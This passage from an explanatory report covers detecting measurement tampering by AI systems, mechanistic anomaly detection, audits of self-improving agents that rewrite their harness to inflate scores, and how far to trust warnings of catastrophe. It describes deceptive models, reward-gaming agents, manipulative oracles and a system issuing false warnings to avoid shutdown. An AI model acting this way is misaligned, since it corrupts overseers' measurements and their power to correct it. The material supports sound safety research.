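The researchers also trained a detector on the true outcomes to find out how well a detector could do. It appears in the table as the ceiling.

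| Technique | Vault | Stories | Rewritten texts | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Best | Almost perfect | Best | Best, but low |
| Simple baselines | Worse than all four techniques | Useless, or rated fakes higher | Worse than the first two techniques | Best without true outcomes |
| Evidence of tampering | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86 | Best technique, well below the ceiling | Worse than the baselines |
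| Dirtiness | 0.91 | Better than the baselines | Better than the baselines | Worse than the baselines |
| Concept erasure | Better than the baselines | Better than the baselines | No gain reported | Worse than the baselines |
| Exclusion | 0.89 | Failed | Failed | Worse than the baselines |

In one place, Roger and colleagues describe the vault results as close to the ceiling, and in another as well short of it. In their online summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they call the evidence probe the best technique on most of the datasets and likely to be useful in practice, but not robust.

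### Why the evidence probe sometimes worked

The evidence probe depends on failed tampering leaving traces. If an AI system hacks one of two cameras, the two recordings will disagree, and the developer can use that case to learn what tampering looks like. Failed tampering leaves such traces in the vault and story sets, but not in the other two. A wrong function often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, so conflicting results there are not a sign of it. This may explain why the probe did worse on those two sets, though they were also harder for the models to predict.

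The probe could detect a trick without prior examples of it. In each version of the vault data, the researchers left out a random quarter of the more difficult action templates, and the detectors performed about as well on programs that used only the omitted templates. Less encouragingly, the scores barely changed when the researchers replaced the programs' keywords and many common words with random letters. This suggests that the models were mainly using patterns in the artificial data rather than an understanding of code.

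The evidence probe had a more serious weakness. It stopped working when the researchers added a note to each story stating whether the auditor would find conflicting results or signs of tampering. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether an auditor would notice tampering, instead of whether any had occurred. Training a whole model from scratch to look for evidence of tampering worked much better, with scores between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions. But retraining a model that had already learned to predict the measurements worked about as poorly as adding a probe to it. If a predictor could infer the auditor's reactions without the note, a probe might make the same mistake.

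The probe also needs a supply of failed attempts, and a skilled tamperer provides few. Suppose each of three measurements can be fooled independently with probability $p$. The share of attempts that leave conflicting measurements is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3.$$

There are six conflicting cases for every complete deception when $p$ is 0.5, but only one for every 33 when $p$ is 0.99. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could produce examples of partial tampering themselves, or that a developer could train a copy of the system to tamper in a safer environment. Either approach would help only if this staged tampering resembled real tampering inside the model.

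Redwood thinks that reliably detecting tampering would solve nearly all ordinary cases of eliciting latent knowledge in which people can measure a concrete outcome well. A reviewer of the work objected that nobody can build such measurements for most of the important tasks people will want AI systems to do. Redwood partly agrees. A power plant has meters, but researchers may be unable to measure whether an intermediate result in alignment research is good.

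### The same test two years later

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, used the vault and the stories again to test a method that needs no failed attempts. They train two classifiers that agree on the trusted cases, then reward them for disagreeing confidently about a small share of the untrusted ones. If "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are good" are the two most natural ways to fit the trusted data, each classifier may learn a different one. The measurements are sometimes good when the diamond is gone, but almost never bad when it is there, so the researchers know that the classifier tracking the diamond should be the more pessimistic one.

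This method came within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the vault and did much better than the simple baselines on the stories, without using any measurements from the untrusted cases. It could therefore work against a system that never left evidence of a failed attempt. However, the developer has to specify the smallest share of cases on which the classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set this at 10%, which was about the actual share of fakes among the untrusted cases. In their tests on other tasks, a version of the method that assumed too much disagreement performed poorly. They propose a way to estimate the share from unlabelled data, but call their rule somewhat ad hoc. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

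The evidence probe remained the best technique. It scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 that Daniels and colleagues cite from 2023. On the bell-curve assumption, a developer catching 95% of the fakes in the stories would wrongly flag about 20% of real successes, down from 55% at the 2023 score. The technique had not changed, and the researchers suspect that the gain came from random differences in how they trained the predictor. They warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. If they are right, the probe needs testing on many separately trained predictors, because its false alarm rate can vary this much by chance.

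Both teams also used small models. The vault predictor had 350 million parameters, and no predictor in the 2023 tests had more than seven billion. A more capable model might represent the diamond more clearly, which would help a probe, but it might also have a clearer representation of what people will believe.

### Good results for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more ambitious approach. A researcher would first explain how the predictor normally reaches a good reading, then flag any good reading it reaches in another way. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

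Normally, the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because light will reflect from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the arrangement is not stable, and the footage looks the same only because the robber copied the original. Even an atom-for-atom replica would violate the usual explanation.

Formally, let $f(x)$ be the strength of the model's prediction that the diamond will look safe in situation $x$, and let $D$ be a set of ordinary situations. For a new situation $x^*$, the detector asks how much of

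$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

the usual explanation accounts for. This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A model might process a strange input in the normal way, or process an ordinary-looking one in a strange way. A deceptive model might give accurate answers in training because it expects to be modified otherwise, and false answers later because they help it take control. The detector would look for this change in the reason for its answers.

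One of the simple tests ARC proposed uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid. In every training example, a single glider passes one sensor and then another 200 steps later. In the test, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors at the same interval. The sensor readings are identical in both cases, so the detector has to distinguish them by how the predictor arrived at those readings.

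Some readers objected that one explanation could cover both real and faked successes. The explanation describes the predictor's calculations, and the predictor's concept of a diamond might not match ours. If a fake also fit that concept, the usual explanation would still apply and the detector would not flag it.

Christiano replied that the detector should consider every partial explanation that accounts for the good readings in training, and raise an alarm if any of them fails in the new case. An explanation that also covers the new case would not prevent the alarm, as long as another covers only the training cases. He doubted that anyone could construct a concrete example of a theft that would get past this check. But a detector that considers many explanations may also raise false alarms, because one of them may fail in a harmless new situation. He acknowledged that the plan did not yet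 solve this problem.

Number theory has an example of two mechanisms that give the same result. If $n$ is prime, $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, for every whole number $x$. This is also true when $n$ is 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$. Someone using this property to test for primes would mistake 561 for one, but a small change to the test corrects the error. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms could not be told apart efficiently, and he asked for counterexamples.

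Another objection was that people often want an AI system to succeed for unusual reasons. A new cancer drug, for instance, would make patients healthy in a way that no training example had. Christiano answered that the detector should check why a patient looks healthy on camera, and that the cure can be new as long as patients look healthy because they are healthy.

Of the techniques that Redwood tested, exclusion comes closest to mechanistic anomaly detection, because it assumes that real successes in both groups have the same cause. It beat the baselines only on the vault, where it scored 0.89. It scored 0.90 there without its training on the individual measurements in apparent successes, so it probably did not work for the reason its designers intended. The full version of mechanistic anomaly detection needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find one in a large network,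 and ARC was still looking for both in 2026.

### Looking for tampering in agents' code

By 2026, researchers could look for tampering by real AI agents. Some agents improve themselves by repeatedly rewriting their harness, the software that runs the model, gives it tools and records its results. An agent can raise its recorded score by getting better at its tasks or by changing how the harness measures its performance. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a long and mostly harmless update in which two lines replace the agent's measured accuracy with 100%.

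To test detectors, the researchers took recorded updates from three such systems and had the model GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits. The two edits in a pair were in the same place and seemed to have the same purpose, but only one was tampering. They then asked eight language models to identify the tampering by reading the code.

When they pointed a model to the edit in question, Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna 89.6%. Finding the tampering without help was harder:

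| Auditor | Tampering found | Harmless edits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Small model trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% |

These auditors work on far more realistic material than the 2023 probes did, and a developer could use them today. But they can detect only tampering that is recognisable in the code, whereas a probe is meant to catch actions that people cannot follow. Sol was also looking for edits it had written itself.

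Wang and colleagues then used Luna to examine published runs of five self-improving systems. Luna flagged tampering in 18.3% to 84.6% of updates, depending on the system. Tampering often persisted in the versions that led to a system's best agent.

These rates are difficult to interpret because nobody knows the true ones. If Luna had a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, independently of the others, it would raise at least one false alarm in 48% of updates containing ten such edits. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, since the harmless edits in the test were meant to resemble tampering. The definition of tampering also ignores intent, so it includes careless mistakes that corrupt the results. Although the findings are good evidence that self-improving agents often damage their own measurements, they are weak evidence that the agents are trying to deceive anyone.

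### When nobody has the true labels

Experimenters who plant the tampering, or who train a model to deny a secret, already know the right answer, but a developer examining a real system would have to establish it some other way.

Human review is expensive and imperfect. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) collects nearly 11,000 records of AI agents at work. In some, METR told the agents to misbehave. In others, the misbehaviour was unprompted, and METR found it by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords and reading the records. People checked 2,690 records and found one of the behaviours in question in 1,676 of them. METR thinks the 8,229 unchecked records are harmless but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, or about 490 records. A developer who used them all as examples of good behaviour would train a detector to accept some misbehaviour. METR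 reports its own monitoring results only for the records that people checked.

A developer can set an alarm threshold without labels. On the vault data, Roger and colleagues did this by fitting two bell curves to the ratings of all the apparent successes and assuming that the lower curve represented the fakes. They aimed to miss 5% of the fakes and missed 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with another. They expect this to be harder with real data, where different kinds of tampering could produce several clusters of ratings. They also needed the true outcomes to confirm that the method had worked.

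The 2023 and 2025 experiments also both used cases fixed in advance, so nothing in them was trying to evade the detector. If a developer penalised an AI system whenever a probe detected tampering, training might teach the system to stop tampering or to tamper in ways the probe missed. Roger and colleagues recommend testing this by training an agent that would benefit from tampering and then checking the true outcomes.

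## Whether predictions of catastrophe deserve more trust than predictions of benefit

Like a tampering detector, any predictor that a developer consults about a plan makes mistakes in both directions. It may forecast a benefit that never comes, or a catastrophe that would never have happened. Some people think forecasts of catastrophe deserve more trust. They may mean that these forecasts are more likely to be true, or only that a developer should act on them even when they are probably false.

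### Believing a warning and acting on it

Toxicologists act cautiously without changing what they believe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they set a safe dose of a chemical for people by taking a dose that animals tolerated in experiments and usually dividing it by 100. They leave this margin because they don't know how sensitive people are, not because they believe people are 100 times as sensitive as animals. They can replace the margin when they find out.

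Some philosophers would let caution affect beliefs as well. A regulator would then give evidence of serious harm more weight than equally good evidence of safety, and would judge the harm more probable than the evidence alone supports. The ethicists Harris and Holm object that this would gradually distort people's beliefs about the world and do more harm than good. Defenders of the idea answer that regulators and scientists have different aims. If a scientist wrongly reports that a chemical causes cancer, other scientists may build on the mistake, whereas a regulator who wrongly declares the chemical safe may poison people. The philosopher Martin Peterson therefore limits the rule to decision-makers, who he thinks should care more about holding beliefs that protect health than about holding true ones.

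A developer can get the same protection without inflating the probability of a catastrophe, by estimating it as honestly as possible and then taking into account how bad the catastrophe would be. Inflating the probability as well would count the same caution twice.

### The plan that wins a search

One good reason to trust forecasts of benefit less is that the plan with the highest predicted value is usually one that the predictor has overrated, because an error in a plan's favour helps it to rank first. Suppose that a predictor estimates the value of 100 plans, and that the true values and the predictor's errors both have an average of zero and a variance of 1. On average, the top-ranked plan will have a predicted value of about 3.5 but a true value of only about 1.8.

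Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose in this way should expect to be disappointed even if their estimates are unbiased. The disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, it averages about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30, according to the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of the figures in their paper. If the true values of the 100 plans were three times as spread out, the average disappointment would fall from 1.8 to 0.8.

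The remedy is to treat each prediction as evidence and combine it with what the developer knew beforehand. If $m$ is the average true value of such plans, $\sigma^2$ the variance of their true values and $\tau^2$ the variance of the errors (with both following bell curves), a plan with a predicted value of $V$ is worth on average

$$\frac{\tau^2 m + \sigma^2 V}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

In the example this halves every prediction. Some readers of the essay wondered where the prior knowledge would come from. Part of it can come from the predictions themselves. If they have a variance of 2 and their errors have a variance of 1, differences in true value must account for the remaining variance of 1. According to a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar article published a year later.

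When every prediction is equally reliable, the correction doesn't change which plan looks best, but it can change whether that plan is worth carrying out. If the best-looking plan costs 2.5, the developer would expect a net gain of 1 without the correction and a net loss of 0.7 with it. When some predictions are less reliable than others, the correction can also change the ranking. One reader of the essay illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labelled accurately. The other nine held 45 coins each, but their labels included large random errors and the highest was 60, so choosing the box with the highest label would yield 45 coins instead of 50.

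However, this argument applies equally to warnings that somebody has searched for. The worst-looking of the 100 plans has a predicted value of about −3.5 and a true value of about −1.8, so the predictor exaggerates its harm by as much as it exaggerates the benefit of the best-looking plan. A safety team that examined 100 scenarios and reported only the most frightening would overstate the danger in the same way. Forecasts of benefit deserve a larger discount only because developers usually search for plans that look good. The chance that a single plan has a predicted value above 3.5 is less than 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 plans does is about 50%.

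### Approval and tampering

A system that gains from having its plans approved has a motive to hide their dangers but none to invent any. Suppose 1% of its plans are catastrophic, and it reports the danger in only 5% of those cases. It also wrongly reports a danger in 0.1% of its safe plans. Out of 10,000 plans, it will raise about 15 alarms, five of them correct. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a plan is catastrophic from 1% to about 34%, while an all-clear lowers it only to 0.95%. People likewise take a confession more seriously than a denial because the person confessing has something to lose.

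Whether a system's predictions are biased toward catastrophe or benefit depends on what people reward. If reviewers praised a system for every danger it reported and never checked whether the dangers were real, it would be rewarded for making them up.

Tampering also tends to produce good readings, because whoever interferes with a sensor usually wants to hide a failure. In Redwood Research's vault cases, a bad reading was therefore more reliable than a good one. But Redwood designed its cases that way, and real sensors also break down. A dead camera fails to show the vault's diamond whether or not it is there, so a developer who sees a bad reading has to rule out an ordinary fault.

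### Jonas and the size of the loss

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis" (quoted in *The Heuristics of Fear*, Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015). He did so because modern technology has worldwide effects that accumulate and may be irreversible, and because people's power to cause them has outgrown their ability to foresee them. Jonas also believed that people know what they don't want much sooner than they know what they want, so imagining a loss can teach them what they value. He called this method the heuristics of fear. He considered it a useful starting point for ethics but not sufficient on its own, and he did not want fear to paralyse anyone.

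Jonas's rule for action was that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, even if the gamble would probably succeed (Claremont Review of Books, *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, contrasts this rule with the precautionary principle, the policy of guarding against serious harm before science has proved the danger. Governments that follow that policy expect to adjust their measures as they learn more. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, so for him the mere possibility of the worst case was enough to forbid the gamble.

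Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, applies Jonas's rule to AI. If the critics of AI are right and nobody pauses its development, everyone dies and future generations are never born. If the enthusiasts are right and the world pauses anyway, it loses only some technological progress and commercial competition. Henriques concludes that even a possible catastrophe would be reason enough to pause, but doubts that a pause will happen.

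The comparison is persuasive if extinction is a realistic possibility and a pause does little harm, but it leaves out the people the delayed technology would have helped. If a pause delayed a cure for a common cancer by five years, many patients would die as a result. Their deaths would not be as bad as extinction, but how much they should count depends on how likely extinction is, and Jonas hoped to avoid that question.

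### An alarm that is usually wrong

A warning can be worth acting on even though it is much less likely to be true than an all-clear. Suppose a developer has 10,000 plans, 1% of which would be catastrophic, and a detector misjudges 5% of the catastrophic plans and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | All-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic plans | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe plans | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
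| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

An alarm is right 16% of the time (95 out of 590) and an all-clear 99.95% of the time (9,405 out of 9,410). All-clears are right more often because most plans were safe to begin with. The detector recognises dangerous and safe plans equally well, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 19 and an all-clear divides them by 19.

This example counts against the claim that predictions of catastrophe are generally more trustworthy than predictions of benefit. The best reply is that the 99.95% figure applies to a cleared plan chosen at random, and developers don't choose plans at random.

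Suppose a search picks the cleared plan with the highest predicted benefit. If the five missed catastrophes look no better than the other plans, the search will pick one of them only about once in 1,900 runs. But whatever hid the danger from the detector may also have made the results look good, as a photograph of the diamond would. The next table assumes that the predicted benefits of the safe plans follow a bell curve, and that those of the missed catastrophes follow the same curve shifted towards higher values.

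| How much better the missed catastrophes look, in standard deviations | Chance that one of them wins the search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 97% |

With a shift of three standard deviations, the developer chooses a catastrophic plan in two searches out of three, even though only five of the 9,410 plans the detector cleared are catastrophic. The developer could still truthfully describe the detector's all-clears as 99.95% reliable.

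A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* sensibly suggests examining the most promising options hardest and trying to prove that they are not as good as they look. Suppose the developer checks the winning plan with a different detector that also has a 5% error rate and makes its mistakes independently. If the second detector clears the plan too, the chance of catastrophe falls from 67% to about 10%, which is still 200 times the risk one would expect from the first detector's record. The second check achieves much less if both detectors have the same blind spot.

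### When to halt

A developer should halt a plan if the probability of catastrophe $p$, multiplied by the loss that halting would avoid, $L$, is greater than the cost of halting, $C$:

$$pL > C.$$

The cost includes whatever good the plan would have done. In the example, $p$ is 16% after an alarm, so halting is worthwhile if the loss is more than about six times the cost, even though the alarm is probably false.

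| What the developer knows about the plan | Probability of catastrophe | Halt if the loss is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the base rate | 1% | 100 times the cost |
| The detector raised an alarm | 16% | 6 times the cost |
| The detector gave an all-clear | 0.05% | 1,900 times the cost |
| It was the best-looking cleared plan (shift of 3) | 67% | 1.5 times the cost |

Without a search, the detector is useful when the loss from a catastrophe is between about 6 and 1,900 times the cost of cancelling the product. If the loss is smaller, the developer should go ahead despite an alarm. If it is larger, the developer should halt even after an all-clear, or find a better detector. Human extinction could easily be more than 1,900 times as bad as cancelling a product, and for losses that large the rule begins to give the same answer as Jonas. He in effect treats the loss as infinite,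 so any probability above zero is too high.

Halting can mean pausing a project for two weeks or abandoning it. A pause sacrifices far less, so a much weaker alarm can justify it. Either way, halting might not prevent the catastrophe. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will carry out the same plan anyway, halting avoids only half of the expected loss, and the threshold after an alarm rises from about 6 to about 12. The probability is uncertain, and some researchers would use a cautious upper estimate instead.

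### Warnings that nobody can check

If the developer halts every plan that sets off the alarm, it prevents 95 catastrophes and gives up 495 safe plans without learning which plans were dangerous. After several years without a catastrophe, critics could dismiss all the warnings as mistakes while supporters count them all as successes.

Jonas anticipated the critics, writing that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, and that it would be very unjust to mock the "alarmists" later because things had turned out well. A publisher's summary of his chapter *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to be "a Cassandra in reverse". Cassandra's prophecies came true because nobody believed them, whereas Jonas wanted people to believe his warnings and so prevent them from coming true. This is a fair defence of somebody whose warning worked, but somebody who was wrong all along can use it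 just as easily. A developer who halts a plan because of a warning can get some evidence about whether the warning was right by studying the plan for longer, or by trying out parts of it where they can do little damage.

Predictors also have very few catastrophes to learn from. A developer can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on thousands of safe plans, but needs plans known to be catastrophic to measure its miss rate. If a detector recognises all ten catastrophes in its test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 26%. At that rate, it would clear 26 of the 100 catastrophic plans in the example instead of five. The developer might not notice the difference, because 99.7% of the detector's all-clears would still be right.

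This uncertainty weakens warnings too. Forecasters predicting a kind of catastrophe that has never happened have to rely on theory, artificial examples or smaller accidents, any of which could make them too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic. The lack of past cases therefore justifies wider margins of error in both directions, but it justifies caution only when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm.

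### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can make itself come true. If investors trust an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) that predicts a fall in share prices, they will sell, and prices will fall. Rubi and Johannes use this example in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* to show that several incompatible forecasts might each turn out to be accurate. Similarly, a forecast that a rival country is about to deploy a dangerous system could prompt a government to deploy its own first.

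Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, put numbers on the effect. In their simulation, a company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose that the company would have made 6 if nobody had seen a forecast. If the oracle predicts 6, the profit will be

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8,$$

so the forecast is too low. The only forecast that comes true when people read it is 10.5, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. An oracle that wanted to be accurate would predict 10.5, a figure that is partly of its own making.

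Warnings are more likely than predictions of benefit to prevent the outcome they predict. For example, a plan might have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its developer might cancel any plan with a forecast risk above 16%. If the oracle forecasts more than 16%, the developer cancels the plan and it causes no catastrophe. If the oracle forecasts 16% or less, the plan goes ahead with a 30% risk. In both cases, the forecast differs from the risk that results from it.

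Rubi and Johannes infer that when a forecast comes true after people have read it, the outcome will tend to look good to those people, because otherwise they would have changed course. There are exceptions. Readers may not realise which of their actions will cause the harm, and in a market crash each investor may have good reason to sell even though selling makes the crash worse. But if a developer rewards an oracle for accuracy on forecasts that people have read, it penalises the oracle for every warning that leads people to prevent the harm. The oracle may learn to warn only of harms that nobody can prevent, or to give reassuring answers that lead people to do something predictable.

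Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the developers switch the oracle off without rewarding it and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The oracle then has no reason to influence its readers, because it gets no reward when someone reads its answer. In the simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero for the forecasts that nobody saw, but not for the published ones, because the network was still predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them.

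A warning should forecast what will happen if the developer ignores the danger, but such a forecast is hard to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle's answer about a medical treatment is informative only if doctors actually try the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. To train an oracle on dangerous plans, a developer would sometimes have to carry out a plan without reading the warning. This might be acceptable for small failures in a laboratory, but not for catastrophes.

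A second oracle can also spoil the method. If people who cannot see the first oracle's answer ask a second oracle, the first will predict a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes note that this could happen if OpenAI and DeepMind each had such an oracle and asked it about the same market.

### False alarms for gain

The argument from motive also gives reason to distrust predictions of catastrophe when somebody benefits from a halt. A company could exaggerate the dangers of a competitor's model to delay its release. A misaligned system could warn that switching it off would cause a disaster, and operators who always gave the bad prognosis priority would have to leave it running. The system would not need good evidence, because Jonas's rule requires only that a catastrophe be possible.

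Deliberate false alarms also make true ones less informative. If a rival caused another 500 false alarms among the 10,000 plans, only 9% of alarms would be correct, and the loss from a catastrophe would have to be more than 11 times the loss from halting to justify a halt. The developer can limit this problem by asking who would gain from a halt and by giving more weight to evidence that other people can check.

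People can also stop heeding alarms that are raised in good faith. Five out of every six alarms in the example are false, and there is a 17% chance that the first ten will all be false. If staff then began ignoring half of the alarms, about half of the catastrophes the detector caught would still happen.

Running a second, independent detector on the 590 flagged plans would reduce false alarms. It would flag about 115 of the plans again, and 90 of those would be real catastrophes, so 78% of alarms would be correct. However, about five more catastrophes would be missed. The developer could instead make responding to alarms less burdensome, which OpenAI attempts to do with its 30-minute deadline for disproving a serious alarm.

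### When halting is the disaster

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that such a rule "leads in no direction at all", because both regulating an activity and leaving it alone create risks. For instance, keeping a new drug off the market protects people from its side effects but leaves them with the disease, so a regulator who took the rule literally could neither approve the drug nor ban it.

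The halting rule shows how serious this objection can be for Jonas. Suppose that a plan has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, but that cancelling it would bring about an equally large catastrophe with probability $q$. An AI system for designing vaccines might be in this position if it could help someone to make a deadly virus but could also stop a natural pandemic. The cost of halting is then mainly $qL$, and the condition $pL > qL$ reduces to

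$$p > q.$$

The loss is the same on both sides, so its size, however large, doesn't affect the choice. The developer has to compare the two probabilities. Trusting predictions of catastrophe more than predictions of benefit doesn't help, because there is a prediction of catastrophe on each side.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein has attacked an unusual version of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases the harm from acting and the harm from waiting were far from equal. People disregarded the danger of asbestos, for example, for lack of proof until it was too late to prevent great harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the principle must be consistent, so a version of it may not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Among the precautions that pass this test,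 he would choose the least burdensome.

This reply answers Sunstein where the risks are lopsided, but it doesn't justify rules that exclude every option with any chance of disaster. Peterson has formulated one such rule, which excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed limit. It would reject all 10,000 plans in the example, even the cleared ones, since each of those still has about a 0.05% chance of being catastrophic. Peterson has also argued that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. His critics say that his proof assumes a complete list of outcomes and a rough idea of their likelihoods, whereas the principle is meant for people who have neither.

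People who agree to be cautious may still disagree about which choice is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. People could add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals drinking the water, but experts disagree about whether it would save the lake. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5.

| | The chemical would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
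|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Somebody who wants to avoid the worst possible outcome will do nothing, because the worst result is then −12 rather than −17. Somebody who wants to avoid the greatest possible regret will add the chemical, because that could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse than adding it. Hansson regards the first approach as the truly precautionary one, but the economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer the second because it takes account of lost benefits. Somebody willing to use probabilities should add the chemical only if they think it has more than a 42% chance of saving the lake.

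Critics also worry that precaution would halt progress by making developers prove that their products are safe. Few defenders of precaution demand absolute proof. They usually ask developers to show safety to some agreed standard. This requirement also gives companies a reason to collect evidence about safety, which they have a reason to avoid if they can sell a product until somebody proves it harmful.

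### When the asymmetry holds

Predictions of benefit deserve less trust than warnings when something has biased the predictions towards good news and nothing comparable has biased the warnings towards bad news. This bias can come from searching for the plan that looks best, from a system that gains when its plans are approved, or from tampering with the sensors. Without any of these, the developer should judge both kinds of forecast by the detector's error rates and the base rate of catastrophe. A prediction that no catastrophe will occur will then usually be more reliable than a warning, because catastrophes are rare.

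The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks it reasonable to respond to a doubtful warning by choosing the option with the best worst case only when four conditions are met: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and the threat is realistic. The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth it might bring. If it isn't met, developers have to weigh the expected loss from a catastrophe against the benefits lost by halting, even if they can only guess at the probability.

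A short pause is much easier to justify than a permanent ban under either approach, because it gives up little and leaves time to find out more. If a company's monitoring system reports that a model in training may have escaped its test environment, stopping to look takes only a few days, so it can be worthwhile even if most such alarms are false. If a competitor claims, without evidence that others can check, that a widely used medical system might someday cause a disaster, a regulator has good reason to investigate but would need much more evidence before switching the system off.

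## Upper bounds on the probability of harm

A developer deciding whether to halt a plan needs to estimate the probability of harm, but several theories of the world may fit the same evidence but give very different estimates. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that uses a cautious upper estimate. The guardrail would consider many theories, weigh each by how well it explains the data, and judge an action by a theory that is plausible and pessimistic.

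They compare this to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, a mistaken majority can overrule a correct warning. If it adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, its estimate can't be lower than the right member's. But one member with a far-fetched theory could then block every action, so the guardrail ignores theories that are too implausible given the data.

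### The two bounds

A theory $\tau$ gives a probability for every possible observation. Before seeing any data, the developer gives each theory a prior weight $P(\tau)$. After data $D$, Bayes' rule changes the weight to

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')},$$

so a theory gains weight if it made the data more probable than its rivals did. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $x$ the situation together with the proposed action, and $H$ a variable that equals 1 if harm follows and 0 if it doesn't. The developer wants to know $P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D)$ but doesn't know which theory is $\tau^*$.

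The simpler bound is for independent observations from a source that does not change, such as tests on random items from one production line. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product. Once there is enough data,

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H=1 \mid x, \tilde\tau, D).$$

This is because the true theory eventually outweighs every other. If another theory still has a larger product, its probability of harm must be higher to make up for its lower weight. The proof requires a list of theories, possibly infinite, in which no two make the same predictions and the true one has a prior weight above zero. It doesn't show how much data is enough, so a developer can't tell whether the bound holds yet.

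An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees. An agent that never opens a valve learns little about what is behind it, so the true theory may never outweigh the rest. However, the true theory's weight is unlikely to collapse. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this weight never falls below $\delta$ times its starting value. If it starts at 10%, for example, the chance that it ever falls below 0.5% is at most 5%. Bengio and colleagues compare 1 divided by the true theory's weight to the price of a share that doesn't rise on average. The chance that such a price ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty.

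The guardrail can therefore drop very implausible theories and still probably keep the true one. It ranks the theories by weight, $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$, and keeps the $n$th theory if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n),$$

where $\alpha$ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. Let $K_\alpha$ be the set of theories it keeps at time $t$, and $D_t$ the data up to then. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that

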